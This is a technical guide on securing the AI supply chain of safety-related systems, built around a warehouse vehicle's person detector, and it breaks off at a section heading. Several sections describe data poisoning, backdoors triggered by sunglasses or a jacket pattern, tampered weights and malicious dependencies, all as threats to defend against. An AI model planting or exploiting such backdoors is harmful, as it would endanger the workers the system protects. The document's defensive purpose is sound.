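# Securing the AI supply chain of safety-related systems: organisational processes, staff competence and model resilience

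## What the AI supply chain is and why it matters for safety

The AI supply chain is all the organisations, data, models, software, hardware and services used to build and run an AI system. Few organisations make all of these parts themselves. For example, a company that wants a machine to recognise people in camera images will usually download a model that someone else trained, buy images to adapt it, and run it on software that volunteers and vendors maintain. If the machine can injure people, a flaw in any of these parts, or a deliberate alteration to one, becomes a safety matter.

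### A warehouse vehicle and where its parts come from

Suppose a vehicle carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work. A person detector, an AI model that finds people in camera images, slows the vehicle when somebody is near. The manufacturer's engineers downloaded a pre-trained model (one that someone else had already trained) from a public site. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, in this case labelled images of warehouse workers bought from a supplier. The detector runs on open-source software in the vehicle's computer. A separate laser scanner, which contains no AI, measures the distance to whatever is ahead and can stop the vehicle, whether the obstacle is a person or a pallet.

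NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of guidance that cyber security agencies of eight countries issued jointly, divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The vehicle has components in each category. Its data are the purchased images and the pictures that the makers of the pre-trained model used, which the manufacturer has never seen. Its software includes the framework that runs the model and the libraries that framework depends on. Its hardware is the camera and the onboard computer, with their drivers and firmware. If the engineers rented servers for fine-tuning, those servers are infrastructure, and the company that runs them is a third-party service.

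Different problems can enter at each of these points. Bad images spoil what the model learns. A model file can carry malicious code that runs when someone loads it, regardless of how the model then handles images. Attackers can break into a hosting company, and NCSC-NZ warns that the customer and provider may each have assumed the other was responsible for preventing this.

Using third-party components can still be safer than building them in-house. The UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) observes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that generic models trained and tested on large amounts of data by an open-source community are likely to be less sensitive to variation in training data. It also encourages using proven AI components, because simpler development makes risk easier to manage. A small vehicle maker that collected all its own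 training images might well end up with a worse detector than one built from an existing model.

### Safety-related systems and functional safety

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related systems. In its basic guide to the standard, the IEC (2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to health, and functional safety as the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. In the guide's example, a sensor in the windings of an electric motor cuts the power if the motor overheats. This is functional safety because the sensor has to detect the heat and respond. Better insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because nothing has to operate.

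A safety-related system is one whose failure could lead to injury, death or serious damage, or one that people rely on to prevent such harm. It includes everything from the sensor through the control logic to the final brake or valve. Railway signalling, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes are examples. The warehouse vehicle has two such systems, one built around the detector and one around the scanner.

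Engineers specify what a safety function must do and how certain it must be to work. In the IEC's example, a machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. Nobody can define "a person is near" as exactly as "5 mm", so the vehicle's maker used a model that learns from pictures. IEC 61508 grades the required certainty in four safety integrity levels. A level 1 function reduces a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a level 4 function by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. In another example from the IEC (2022), an accident would kill one person about once in ten years, and a safety function that reduces the risk 80-fold makes that about once in 800 years.

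"Integrity" in that phrase means the likelihood that the function works. For a supply chain, the relevant meaning is the one used in security, where a component has integrity if it is what its maker produced and nobody has altered it without authority.

### Random failures and systematic faults

Under IEC 61508, a hardware failure is random when it happens at a random time and results from degradation, such as a relay wearing out. A systematic failure has a definite cause, which can only be removed by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. The underlying fault is present in the design or component from the start and appears every time its triggering conditions occur. The boundary between the two is not entirely clear. Morgan (2018) pointed out in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety specialists,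 that a stray photon flipping a bit in memory is random but hardly degradation.

Engineers can measure how often relays of one type fail, and can combine the failure rates of a system's parts into a rate for the whole system. Software fails because somebody specified or wrote it wrongly, not because it wears out, and it fails the same way each time the same circumstances return. Such faults are called systematic, as opposed to random. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, therefore covers both random and systematic errors in hardware design but only systematic errors in software design, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) states that probabilistic methods are not valid for systematic faults, so the analysis has to be qualitative. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of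 AI-Based Systems* (2026) adds that counting software failures as if they were random does little to uncover the design problems that cause them.

Duplication, the usual remedy, also fails to protect against systematic faults. If one protection channel fails once in a hundred demands, two independent channels will fail together only once in ten thousand. Bell, of the UK's Health and Safety Executive, explains that this calculation does not hold for systematic faults, because an error in the software specification makes the duplicated parts fail at the same moment. A second camera on the warehouse vehicle, feeding a second copy of the same detector, would probably miss the same person. A channel that uses a different technology, such as the laser scanner, is more likely to help, although Bell adds that diversity may help less in software, where most mistakes lie in the specification that both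 versions share.

These faults are common. The Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 44 per cent to the specification, 15 per cent to design and implementation, and 6 per cent to installation and commissioning. Nearly two thirds of the incidents came from faults introduced before the equipment entered service. Changes made after commissioning caused another 20 per cent. The sample is small and comes from chemical plant and machinery, but it suggests that engineers should care as much about what goes into a system as about how it ages.

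### Why tampering produces a systematic fault

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The IET gives the example of a face recognition model that learned from altered training data to associate sunglasses with an authorised person, allowing an intruder in sunglasses to enter a hazardous site. In the warehouse, poisoned images could make the detector miss anyone wearing a certain pattern on a jacket.

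Under the IEC definition, that is a systematic fault. Every vehicle that uses the model has the fault, which appears whenever the pattern does. The passage of time alone does not trigger it, and fixing it requires replacing or retraining the model rather than fitting spare parts.

Some specialists want to put numbers on systematic faults in learned components. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that safety standards set probabilistic targets for a whole safety function but none for its software. It argues that learned components very probably retain some systematic faults and that good techniques exist for estimating how often they will be activated in operation, so engineers can derive a target for the component from the target for the whole function. This is reasonable for accidental faults, because the manufacturer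 can run the detector on a large sample of images similar to those from the warehouse and count the people it misses.

The estimate holds only if the conditions that activate the fault occur about as often in testing as in use. An attacker has good reason to choose a trigger that testers won't think of, and can decide when and where it appears. A detector that misses one person in ten thousand during tests might miss everyone who wears the trigger pattern. How often that happens depends on the attacker's intentions, for which there is no failure rate. Safety engineers therefore have to treat a compromised component as they treat other systematic faults, by working to keep it out and designing the system to survive it.

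### What AI adds to an old problem

Attackers also tamper with ordinary software from third parties, but a reviewer can read its source code and, in a well-run safety project, trace each piece back to a requirement. This tracing fails for machine learning. As the IET describes it, engineers know the steps of the learning algorithm, but the training data determine the resulting behaviour. The finished model is a file of numerical weights, the values that turn pixels into a verdict of "person" or "no person". An inspector cannot search these weights, as a programmer could search code, for a line that makes an exception for a certain jacket. NCSC-NZ warns that malicious changes to a model can be hard to detect before testing, and that attackers can hide ordinary malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan.

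AI supply chains are also new in that a model's behaviour depends on data the buyer may never see. Someone who downloads a pre-trained model usually gets the weights and perhaps a description of the training data. Poisoning is hard to spot in a very large dataset, even for someone who has the data. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) assumes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

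Standard tools for checking files help with part of this. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved that exact version of the file. With either one, the vehicle's maker can confirm that the purchased images arrived as the supplier released them. If somebody poisoned the images before the supplier computed the hash, the check will still pass. To look further back, the buyer needs provenance, which is the record of where a component came from, who made it, what it was made from and how.

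### Organisational processes, competent people, resilient models

The IET says that makers of safety-related systems with third-party components may need "techniques to add resilience to AI models, organisational processes and personnel competence". It refers readers to ETSI for detail.

Organisational processes are the routines by which a company lists, chooses, checks, approves and replaces components. The vehicle's maker might keep a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components and their versions, which for AI also covers models and datasets. It might also reject any model file whose signature fails verification, and store a known good state, an earlier, verified version of the system that its engineers can restore if an update goes wrong.

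Those routines work only if the people carrying them out are competent. The IET says the work requires knowledge of security, AI technology, functional safety and the environment in which the system will operate. Few people know all four fields well. A data scientist who can fine-tune the detector may not know how the vehicle's stopping distance was calculated, and a safety engineer may take a valid signature as evidence that the model is good. Industry had a similar problem when it first brought computers into safety systems in the 1980s. Bell's list of what went wrong then includes justified concern about the competence of the people doing the work.

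Resilience techniques are meant to keep the system safe even if a bad component gets through. Developers can, for example, train several models on different data and investigate when the models disagree. They can also add a non-AI safeguard, such as the laser scanner on the vehicle. If the detector misses someone, the vehicle approaches at full speed, so the scanner protects that person only if the vehicle can stop within the scanner's range.

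Bell similarly divides conventional safety engineering into avoiding faults and tolerating them. Organisational processes mostly help to avoid faults, resilience helps to tolerate them, and both need competent staff. If any of the three is missing, the others do not make up for it. Even a perfect signature check admits images that the supplier had already poisoned, and a resilient design may fail against a fault that nobody on the team knew to expect.

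### Security-informed safety

Safety engineers once treated malicious attacks as outside their responsibility. The IEC's 2004 guide stated that IEC 61508, then in its first edition, did not cover precautions against unauthorised people damaging a system's functional safety. The IET now says that safety and security should be addressed together throughout a system's life, an approach it calls "security-informed safety". Nobody can guarantee that an insecure system is safe, although security alone does not make a system safe.

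The vehicle illustrates both halves. Suppose anyone with access to the maintenance network can replace the detector's weights. The manufacturer's test results, however good, describe the file its engineers tested, which may no longer be the file in the vehicle. An assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, then fails because its evidence may not apply to the file in use. Now suppose the weights are genuine and nobody can alter them, but the purchased images contained no one crouching to pick up a dropped box. The detector's integrity is intact, but the vehicle may still drive towards a crouching worker.

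For safety-related systems, the IET ranks integrity and availability above confidentiality, which often comes first in office computing. A safety-related system must be unaltered and must work when needed. Confidentiality still matters because attackers can exploit a weakness more easily if it is widely known.

### The standards and guidance

The documents on AI supply chains come mostly from the security field. *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) is a report by an industry group within ETSI. According to its abstract, the report was motivated by the scarcity of suitable training data, which leads developers to use less suitable sources, and by research showing that tampering with training data is a workable attack. An ETSI technical committee later adopted the group's work programme and in January 2025 published a report under the same title, TR 104 048. It reviews how developers obtain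 training data and which data-sharing protocols exist, then looks for gaps that new standards might fill. ETSI EN 304 223, the baseline standard of December 2025, is broader and sets security requirements for AI models and systems from design to end of life. One of its thirteen principles is to secure the supply chain.

The eight-country guidance is for any organisation that develops, buys or deploys AI. It describes the risks in each part of the supply chain, along with measures against them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published it in October 2025 with partner agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and updated it in March 2026.

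The functional safety standard IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems from first concept to decommissioning, and sectors such as machinery and process plant have derived their own standards from it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, covers AI in functional safety, including AI that performs a safety function, such as the vehicle's detector, and non-AI functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, such as the vehicle's scanner. ISO and IEC had by that month approved a project, TS 22440, to turn that material into preliminary requirements. When the IET wrote its guidance in 2024, it found no generally agreed body of knowledge on what process would be sufficient to assure the safety of AI in safety-related systems.

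## Listing the components and working out what a compromise could cause

The vehicle's maker can protect only the components it knows about, so it starts with an inventory. For each component, its engineers then trace how tampering, or a component that was unsuitable from the start, could affect the detector's output and lead to an injury. They use the results to rank the components and decide how much checking each one gets.

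### What to record for each component

An entry needs at least a name, an exact version and a hash, so that nobody confuses one file with another. The engineers would list the pre-trained model, the purchased images and the fine-tuned model they made from both. They would also list the software framework and its libraries, the camera, and the onboard computer with its accelerator (the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic). Drivers and firmware get their own entries because a vendor can change them without changing the hardware. Services, such as rented servers and the site that hosted the model, also get entries.

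Supplier names need more care, because the organisation that delivers a component often did not make it. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) propose separate fields for a model's supplier and its origin. The supplier is whoever the buyer obtained the model from, and the origin is whoever created, trained or published it. A lineage field names any earlier models it derives from. If the detector's engineers downloaded a hobbyist's compressed copy of a university's model, an entry that gave only the download site would omit both the hobbyist and the university.

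The same applies to the images. The company that sold them may have bought some from a broker, generated others by computer and paid a contractor to draw boxes around people. The contractor decided what counted as a person in each image, so the inventory should name it. Friedman and Leiserson also include data used only for evaluation and testing. If the same contractor labelled the test images, its mistakes could appear in both the training and test sets, and the tests would not reveal them.

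### The CycloneDX and SPDX formats

Software companies already exchange bills of materials in two main formats. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a foundation that works on software security, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. Both now have fields for AI. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group extended SPDX. It notes that organisations tend to prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and for automated software builds.

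CycloneDX lists a model as a component alongside ordinary libraries. The model's entry has a name, type, version, package identifier, description and licence, plus links to source code, datasets and documentation. It can also contain a model card, a structured description of the model's purpose, training, evaluation and limitations.

SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, adds an AI profile and a Dataset profile. The AI profile covers a model's identity, architecture, training and known risks, and the Dataset profile covers the data's origin, collection, preparation, intended use and known biases. The working group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. It made only five mandatory in the AI profile and six in the Dataset profile, because it preferred a small set that companies would fill in. A file can therefore satisfy the standard with most of its optional fields empty.

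Either format would serve the vehicle's maker, who should probably choose whichever its suppliers and its vulnerability scanner already support.

### What the official guidance asks for

In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published general guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, together with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from 13 other countries. It replaces a 2021 US document that asked only for a product's direct dependencies. An SBOM should now list every component, including the components of components. Its author must also state whether each missing item is unknown or deliberately withheld.

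This guidance applies to AI software but adds no AI-specific fields. It also lets authors leave out files that are not code. Training images are not code, and arguably neither are model weights, so a vehicle maker that followed only this document could omit the two things that most affect whether the detector recognises people.

*SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) covers that gap. Cyber security agencies of the G7 countries published it with the European Commission in May 2026, and it is meant to supplement an ordinary software list. Its 50 elements fall into seven groups, which cover the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. For a model, they include a hash of the weights, known limitations and the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. For a dataset, they include the collection method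 and the labelling steps. For hardware, they include a link to a separate list.

All of this is voluntary, and Friedman and Leiserson object that optional elements cannot serve as a minimum. They add that some elements, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that companies would fill them in differently. They suggest starting with a shorter set that suppliers can provide today, and they consider the history of how a dataset was cleaned and filtered too poorly defined to require yet. This approach makes sense for a list that thousands of companies exchange and search automatically. The vehicle's maker still needs the processing history of its images, even as free text, because a careless filter could have removed every picture of a person partly hidden by a shelf.

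Some information will not be available. According to Friedman and Leiserson, many of the largest commercial model developers treat their training data as a trade secret. They recommend recording the gap as a "known unknown". The entry for the detector's original training images might read "unknown". This is useful because it identifies missing information that only testing can partly make up for.

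### How complete the lists are in practice

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) measures how complete a component list buyers can expect for public models. The study covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each from Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. An OWASP tool built a CycloneDX list from each model's public pages and scored its completeness out of 100. The average was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

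Every list included the basic fields that identify a model. The model-card fields, which hold most of what a safety engineer wants to know, were on average only 19.5 per cent complete. About 73 per cent of the lists gave a licence, but only 39 per cent named any dataset.

Some of the gaps may come from the tool. The field for compliance with standards was empty in all 97,940 lists, which suggests that the tool could not extract it. On the other hand, the score gives 20 points for basic fields that were always filled, and it measures whether information is present, not whether it is correct. The finding that matters for the vehicle is fairly robust. An engineer who downloads a popular model will more often than not get no machine-readable record of its training data.

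Lists that companies generate for their own products should be better, since the companies have the development records. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that builds SPDX lists from such records. On eight projects, it was highly accurate for structured fields, such as versions, but did less well at writing prose descriptions. A person should therefore write or check the entry on the detector's limitations. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) found that most studies of generation tools for ordinary software also report inaccurate output.

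Plexal, a British innovation company, and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) surveyed organisations for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), and 78 per cent of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations took part, all ahead of a workshop on the subject, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

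### What a list cannot show

A complete and accurate list describes what a system consists of, but Friedman and Leiserson stress that it cannot capture how the system behaves. If somebody poisons an image set before the supplier hashes it, the set's entry can still be complete and accurate. CISA likewise distinguishes between whether the list's signature is valid and whether its contents are accurate.

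A component list also doesn't show what a compromise could cause. The G7 working group considered adding an element for how much a system decides on its own, which it thought could help in judging the impact of a compromise. It left the element out, partly because countries may handle the matter differently, including through safety requirements. The inventory will therefore record that the vehicle contains a certain model but not that the model controls the vehicle's speed near people, so the engineers have to add that themselves.

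### Tracing who could alter a component, and when

For each component on the list, the engineers ask who could alter it, at what stage, and what wrong output would follow. The detector can miss a person, report one who is not there, put a person in the wrong place, or respond too late. The engineers should trace each possible compromise to one of these errors or to an effect outside the detector, such as malicious code interfering with other programs on the onboard computer.

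Two published taxonomies help to find the paths. Plexal and GCSCC divide the supply chain into five layers: hardware, compute infrastructure, an AI core (data, algorithm and model), deployment, and integration with users and other systems. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an open industry project, has four dimensions (data, model, application and infrastructure) and covers each of them twice, once for making a model and once for building it into a product.

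Plexal and GCSCC agree with the Coalition on most of the threats, but the two sources make different ones easy to find. Plexal and GCSCC give hardware its own layer and list altered firmware and unverified chips among its weaknesses. The Coalition has no hardware layer, and by infrastructure it mostly means cloud platforms, storage and the software that manages them. The Plexal and GCSCC version is therefore the better guide to hardware for a vehicle with its own camera and computer. Plexal and GCSCC also identify "grey zones", where control or accountability is unclear. Several apply to the vehicle, including small computers in the field that often go without security updates, outsourced labelling, pre-trained models and open-source packages.

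The Coalition covers timing better. From its two stages, the engineers can see that the same weights file is exposed repeatedly. An insider could change it in storage, replace a checkpoint (a version saved partway through training), or tamper with it when engineers convert it to the format the onboard computer needs. The Coalition also treats evaluation as part of the chain, because someone who can falsify test results can get a bad model approved. Much of the rest concerns language models and the documents they retrieve, so the vehicle's maker can skip it.

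Plexal and GCSCC use backdoors as a case study, which applies directly to the detector. An attacker could poison the original training images, publish a model that already contains the backdoor, or poison the images for fine-tuning. In the last case, the model may already have passed its safety checks before the attack. Strangers handled the original images, whereas the purchased ones came from a company under contract to the maker.

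The Coalition's tables give an impact for each threat, but it is typically something like "model misbehavior". Plexal and GCSCC list safety-critical failure among the risks to organisations but don't trace how a particular component would lead to one. Hazard analysis is needed to connect a wrong output to an injury.

### From a wrong output to a hazard

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), takes its definitions from IEC 61508. Harm is physical injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. In the warehouse, the moving vehicle is a hazard, the vehicle hitting a worker is a hazardous event, and the worker's broken leg is the harm.

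Failing to detect a person leads to injury only if the vehicle is moving, the person is in its path and nothing else stops the vehicle in time. The engineers write down these conditions for each wrong output, because another measure could prevent the injury by removing any one of them. A late detection has much the same result as a missed one, because the vehicle has already covered part of its stopping distance at full speed.

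False alarms can be dangerous even though they only slow the vehicle down. Warehouse staff who lose time to constant false alarms may well find a way to switch the detector off, and risk assessment under IEC 61508 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse of this kind. A dataset with pallets wrongly labelled as people could therefore lead to an injury, even if the detector passed every test for missed people.

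Engineers cannot put a probability on tampering because deliberate attacks have no failure rate. They can more sensibly rank tampering with each component by how severe the injury would be and how many independent protections would remain, using the number of people able to alter the component to break ties.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers a way to judge how demanding the safety case for an AI function will be, based on the AI's role in the system (the usage level) and how well existing methods can deal with the technology (the technology class).

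| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically | The person detector, which slows the vehicle |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make its decisions automatically | A model that only warns technicians of a dirty camera lens |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while developing the safety-related system; B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if it cannot | A tool that suggests labels for the detector's training images (B1) |
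| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner that sends vehicles through busier aisles, so that the safety functions have to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because engineers have separated the two | A battery forecaster on its own computer |

Engineers can develop and review class I AI under existing functional safety standards. A small model with a few understandable rules might qualify. Class II does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can still identify the properties it needs and find methods, such as additional testing, to achieve them. For class III, they cannot identify such a set of properties and methods. A class III model at level A1 therefore has no recognised route to an adequate safety case, whereas at level D the technology class hardly matters.

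The detector is at level A1 and, as a neural network trained on pictures, in class II at best. Many of the methods that would justify class II depend on knowing what the training data covered. If the makers of the pre-trained model disclose nothing about this data, the manufacturer has to rely on its own fine-tuning images and tests, so its argument for class II is weaker.

The manufacturer could also try to lower the detector's usage level by declaring the laser scanner the only safety function. The detector would then drop to level C, as a convenience that makes emergency stops rarer. That would be legitimate only if the scanner alone could protect people at the vehicle's full speed. Otherwise, the detector would still have a safety function, even if the documents classified it as a convenience.

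The scheme grades AI technology, so it has no level for a camera driver or a set of purchased images. For supply-chain purposes, a reasonable rule is to scrutinise each component as closely as the most critical function it can influence. The images used to train the level A1 detector and the driver that delivers its pictures then get the same scrutiny as the detector.

### The vehicle's components in order of priority

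The table below assumes that the scanner has its own connection to the brakes, that one maintenance tool loads both the detector's weights and the scanner's settings, and that the maker has recently bought an expensive AI model to forecast when batteries need replacing.

| Component | Possible compromise | Effect on the vehicle | What would still prevent injury | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance tool | An intruder replaces the detector's weights and shortens the distance at which the scanner stops the vehicle | Neither protection acts in time | An emergency stop button, if someone reaches it | Highest |
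| Pre-trained model | Its publisher, or someone using the publisher's account, hides a backdoor | Vehicle keeps full speed towards anyone showing the trigger | The scanner, if the vehicle can stop within its range | High |
| Purchased images | The labelling contractor leaves some people unmarked, by mistake or on purpose | Vehicle keeps full speed towards people who look similar | The scanner, under the same condition | High |
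| Open-source framework and libraries | An attacker publishes a malicious version | Detections disappear or arrive late | The scanner, because its stop signal bypasses the onboard computer | High |
| Rented training server | Someone with access swaps the finished weights | Same as for the pre-trained model | The scanner, under the same condition | High during fine-tuning |
| Camera, accelerator and their drivers | A faulty or altered driver keeps repeating an old picture | Detector works from a picture of an empty aisle | The scanner, and an alarm that sounds when the picture stops changing | Medium |
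| Battery forecaster | The vendor ships a model that predicts badly | Vehicle runs out of power in an aisle | Brakes that engage when the power fails | Low |

The maintenance tool comes first because it can defeat both protections at once. It contains no AI, so an inventory limited to AI components would have missed it. A frozen picture from the camera driver would hide everybody, but the driver ranks below the model because a simple automatic check can catch the fault. A backdoor in the model affects fewer people but may stay hidden for years.

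The ranking of the components depends on assumptions about the vehicle's wiring and software layout. If the scanner's stop signal passed through the onboard computer, a malicious library could block it, and the libraries would rank as high as the maintenance tool. Engineers should therefore redo the table whenever the wiring or software layout changes, even if every component stays the same.

### Where the analysis goes wrong

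Many component lists name only the first supplier. For example, a vehicle maker might record "warehouse images" and the company that sold them, but not the contractor that labelled them. If another customer discovers months later that the contractor's staff had been altering labels, the vehicle maker could search its inventory for the contractor, find nothing and conclude that it is unaffected. CISA wants recipients of a list to be able to draw that conclusion about a newly reported vulnerability, but it is safe only when the list includes suppliers at every level.

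In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public repository under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and stole data from the computers of people who installed it. An inventory that listed only PyTorch would not have shown whether the malicious package was installed. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that machine learning engineers cannot reasonably track every such dependency by hand, and recommends using automated tools instead.

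Teams also rank components by price or novelty. The battery forecaster cost the most and is the newest AI on the vehicle, so it is likely to get a long review and senior managers' attention. The pre-trained model was free and the maintenance tool has been in use for years, so both are likely to get less scrutiny. A team with one week for checks could easily spend most of it on the forecaster, although it is the only component in the table whose failure leaves the vehicle stationary.

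## Assigning roles and making sure staff are competent

The vehicle's maker now knows which components to check most closely, and it needs people who can do those checks. A buyer who has never dealt with a labelling company may not notice that the supplier left out the contractor's name. An engineer who can't interpret the hazard analysis may adjust the detector and unknowingly shorten the distance at which it detects people.

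### What competence means in functional safety

Under IEC 61508, everyone who works on a safety-related system, including managers, should have "appropriate training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications relevant to the specific duties" they perform. Their employer also has to assess and document this competence. The UK's Health and Safety Executive explains how in *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), which it issued with two professional bodies. When the guidance appeared, the standard only recommended competence, though the latest committee draft made it mandatory. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, but those that do will normally satisfy British law. The 61508 Association, an industry group, still includes it on its *Competence Guidelines* page.

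Competence is specific to a duty, so someone who is competent in one job may not be competent in another. HSE gives the example of someone who writes good software for engine management but doesn't know how a computer-based suspension system fails. Until they learn this, they are not fully competent to write suspension software, even within the same industry. Similarly, an engineer who has spent five years building detectors that count shoppers knows a lot about finding people in images, but may not be competent to build a safety-related detector, because they have worked where missing one person in fifty hardly matters.

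HSE expects people to have the necessary knowledge, to appreciate their own limitations and to be willing to point them out. HSE's web page *Why is competence important?* adds that training alone is not enough, because people consolidate skills through practice. According to the page, poor management of competence contributed to the accidents at Esso's Longford gas plant and BP's Texas City refinery.

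Under the 2007 guidance, a company first lists the activities that affect safety, groups them into roles, and writes down what each role requires. An assessor then checks each person against those requirements. In HSE's illustration, the assessor considers an experienced software designer for a role involving shutdown systems for chemical plants. He presents a sound design from a car plant, but the assessor notes that he has no specific expertise in shutdown systems. A person with a minor shortfall may still do a similar job under closer supervision.

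The assessor records their own name, which criteria the person met, in what context, with what restrictions and for how long the result is valid. Staff should do only the work their record covers, and HSE wants employers to empower them to refuse any other work.

### Covering four fields with one team

The IET's four fields are security, AI technology, functional safety and the system's operating environment. The IET warns that safety engineers and AI specialists rarely have experience of each other's field. Mistakes are therefore likely where a decision in one field affects another.

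Suppose warehouse staff complain that the vehicle slows for no reason. The detector scores each possible person and reports only those above a set threshold, so a data scientist raises the threshold. False alarms fall and the test report looks better. However, distant and half-hidden people tend to get low scores, so the detector now reports them later. At 2 metres per second, a half-second delay leaves the vehicle one metre less in which to stop. The laser scanner will also have to make more emergency stops. The IET expects a badly tuned algorithm to place this kind of extra demand on a protective system.

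Everyone was competent in their own field, but the data scientist needed either to know how the stopping distance was calculated or to be required to ask someone who did. HSE therefore tells employers to set competence requirements for the team as a whole as well as for each role. The vehicle's maker could name a lead and a deputy for each of the four fields, then list the decisions that need expertise from two fields, such as changing the threshold or replacing the camera.

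The operating environment is the easiest field to leave out, because no university course covers this particular warehouse. The person who knows it may be a shift supervisor who has seen workers crouch behind pallets to read labels, or who remembers that everyone wears dark coats in the loading bay in January. The buyer needs this knowledge before ordering images, and the testers need it too.

The IET notes that knowledge of past errors can become so embedded in the practice of older disciplines that people no longer recognise it. On the vehicle, the scanner has its own connection to the brakes. An AI specialist who joins the project may see this connection as redundant and propose sending both signals through the onboard computer, which would let a malicious library block the scanner as well. A safety engineer should be able to explain why the separate connection is there.

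### Eight roles for the vehicle

The table shows one way to divide the work. The term "data custodian" comes from ETSI, which uses it for whoever controls permissions for the data and looks after its integrity. "Operator" here means the person who supervises vehicles on the warehouse floor.

| Role | What the person must be able to do | How an assessor tests it | Access it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
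| Buyer | Find out who made, labelled and altered a component, and notice when an answer is missing | The buyer reviews an old supplier file from which the assessor has removed several facts | Can place orders, but cannot add files to the training store |
| Data custodian | Keep approved images unchanged and trace each one to its source | The custodian traces images picked at random and finds a file that a colleague has altered | Can add and remove images, but cannot train models |
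| Model engineer | Fine-tune the detector and predict how a change affects the distance at which it sees people | The engineer repeats an earlier training run from its records, then predicts and measures the effect of a new threshold | Can read the images and work in the development environment, but cannot load models onto vehicles in service |
| Security tester | Find altered components and hidden behaviour | The tester examines several models, some of which a colleague has tampered with | Has copies of models and data on an isolated computer |
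| Safety engineer | Trace a change in the detector to its effect on stopping distance and injury | The engineer analyses a past change, and the assessor compares the result with the agreed analysis | Can edit the hazard analysis and block a release |
| Release approver | Decide whether the evidence applies to this exact file, and refuse if it does not | The approver judges mock releases, one of which contains test results for an earlier version | Holds one of the two keys needed for a release |
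| Maintainer | Load an approved version, confirm that it is running and restore the previous one | The maintainer does this on a test vehicle, with one invalid package among the files | Can use the maintenance tool, with approved versions only |
| Operator | Recognise that a vehicle is not slowing as it should, and take it out of use | The operator responds to a staged fault on the warehouse floor | Can start, stop and report a vehicle, but cannot change its settings |

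Each test asks the candidate to do a piece of their real work on a case where the assessor already knows the answer. A candidate can't pass by reciting what data poisoning is. The assessor has to prepare new cases each time, because a data custodian who has heard from a colleague which file was altered will go straight to it.

People who assess staff competence need to be assessed themselves, and HSE wants them to be as free of conflicts of interest as possible. This is difficult for a small manufacturer whose only security specialist is the person being assessed. The manufacturer could pay an outside specialist to set and mark the test. ETSI already recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system, and the same contract might cover both the security testing and the staff assessment.

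A company of twenty people won't have eight specialists, so some staff will hold several roles. It is acceptable for one person to be both buyer and data custodian if someone else reviews deliveries. A model engineer shouldn't test the security of their own model or approve its release, because they would be looking for mistakes they have already missed.

How strictly staff are assessed should depend on the hazard analysis. According to HSE's *Core topic 1*, a guide for inspectors of sites where major accidents can happen, competence arrangements should be linked to the hazard analysis and key procedures, and should go beyond one-off training. On the vehicle, the maintenance tool ranked highest because it can change both the detector's weights and the scanner's settings. The maintainer's assessment should therefore be among the most demanding, even though the job involves little AI and may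 be the lowest paid of the technical roles. Maintainers often work for a dealer or a customer, and HSE expects the company to be as confident in suppliers' and contractors' staff as in its own.

Managers are also in scope, and HSE includes those whose main contribution to safety is a financial or commercial decision. For example, a sales director who promises delivery in three weeks limits the time available for security testing.

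### Making access depend on assessed competence

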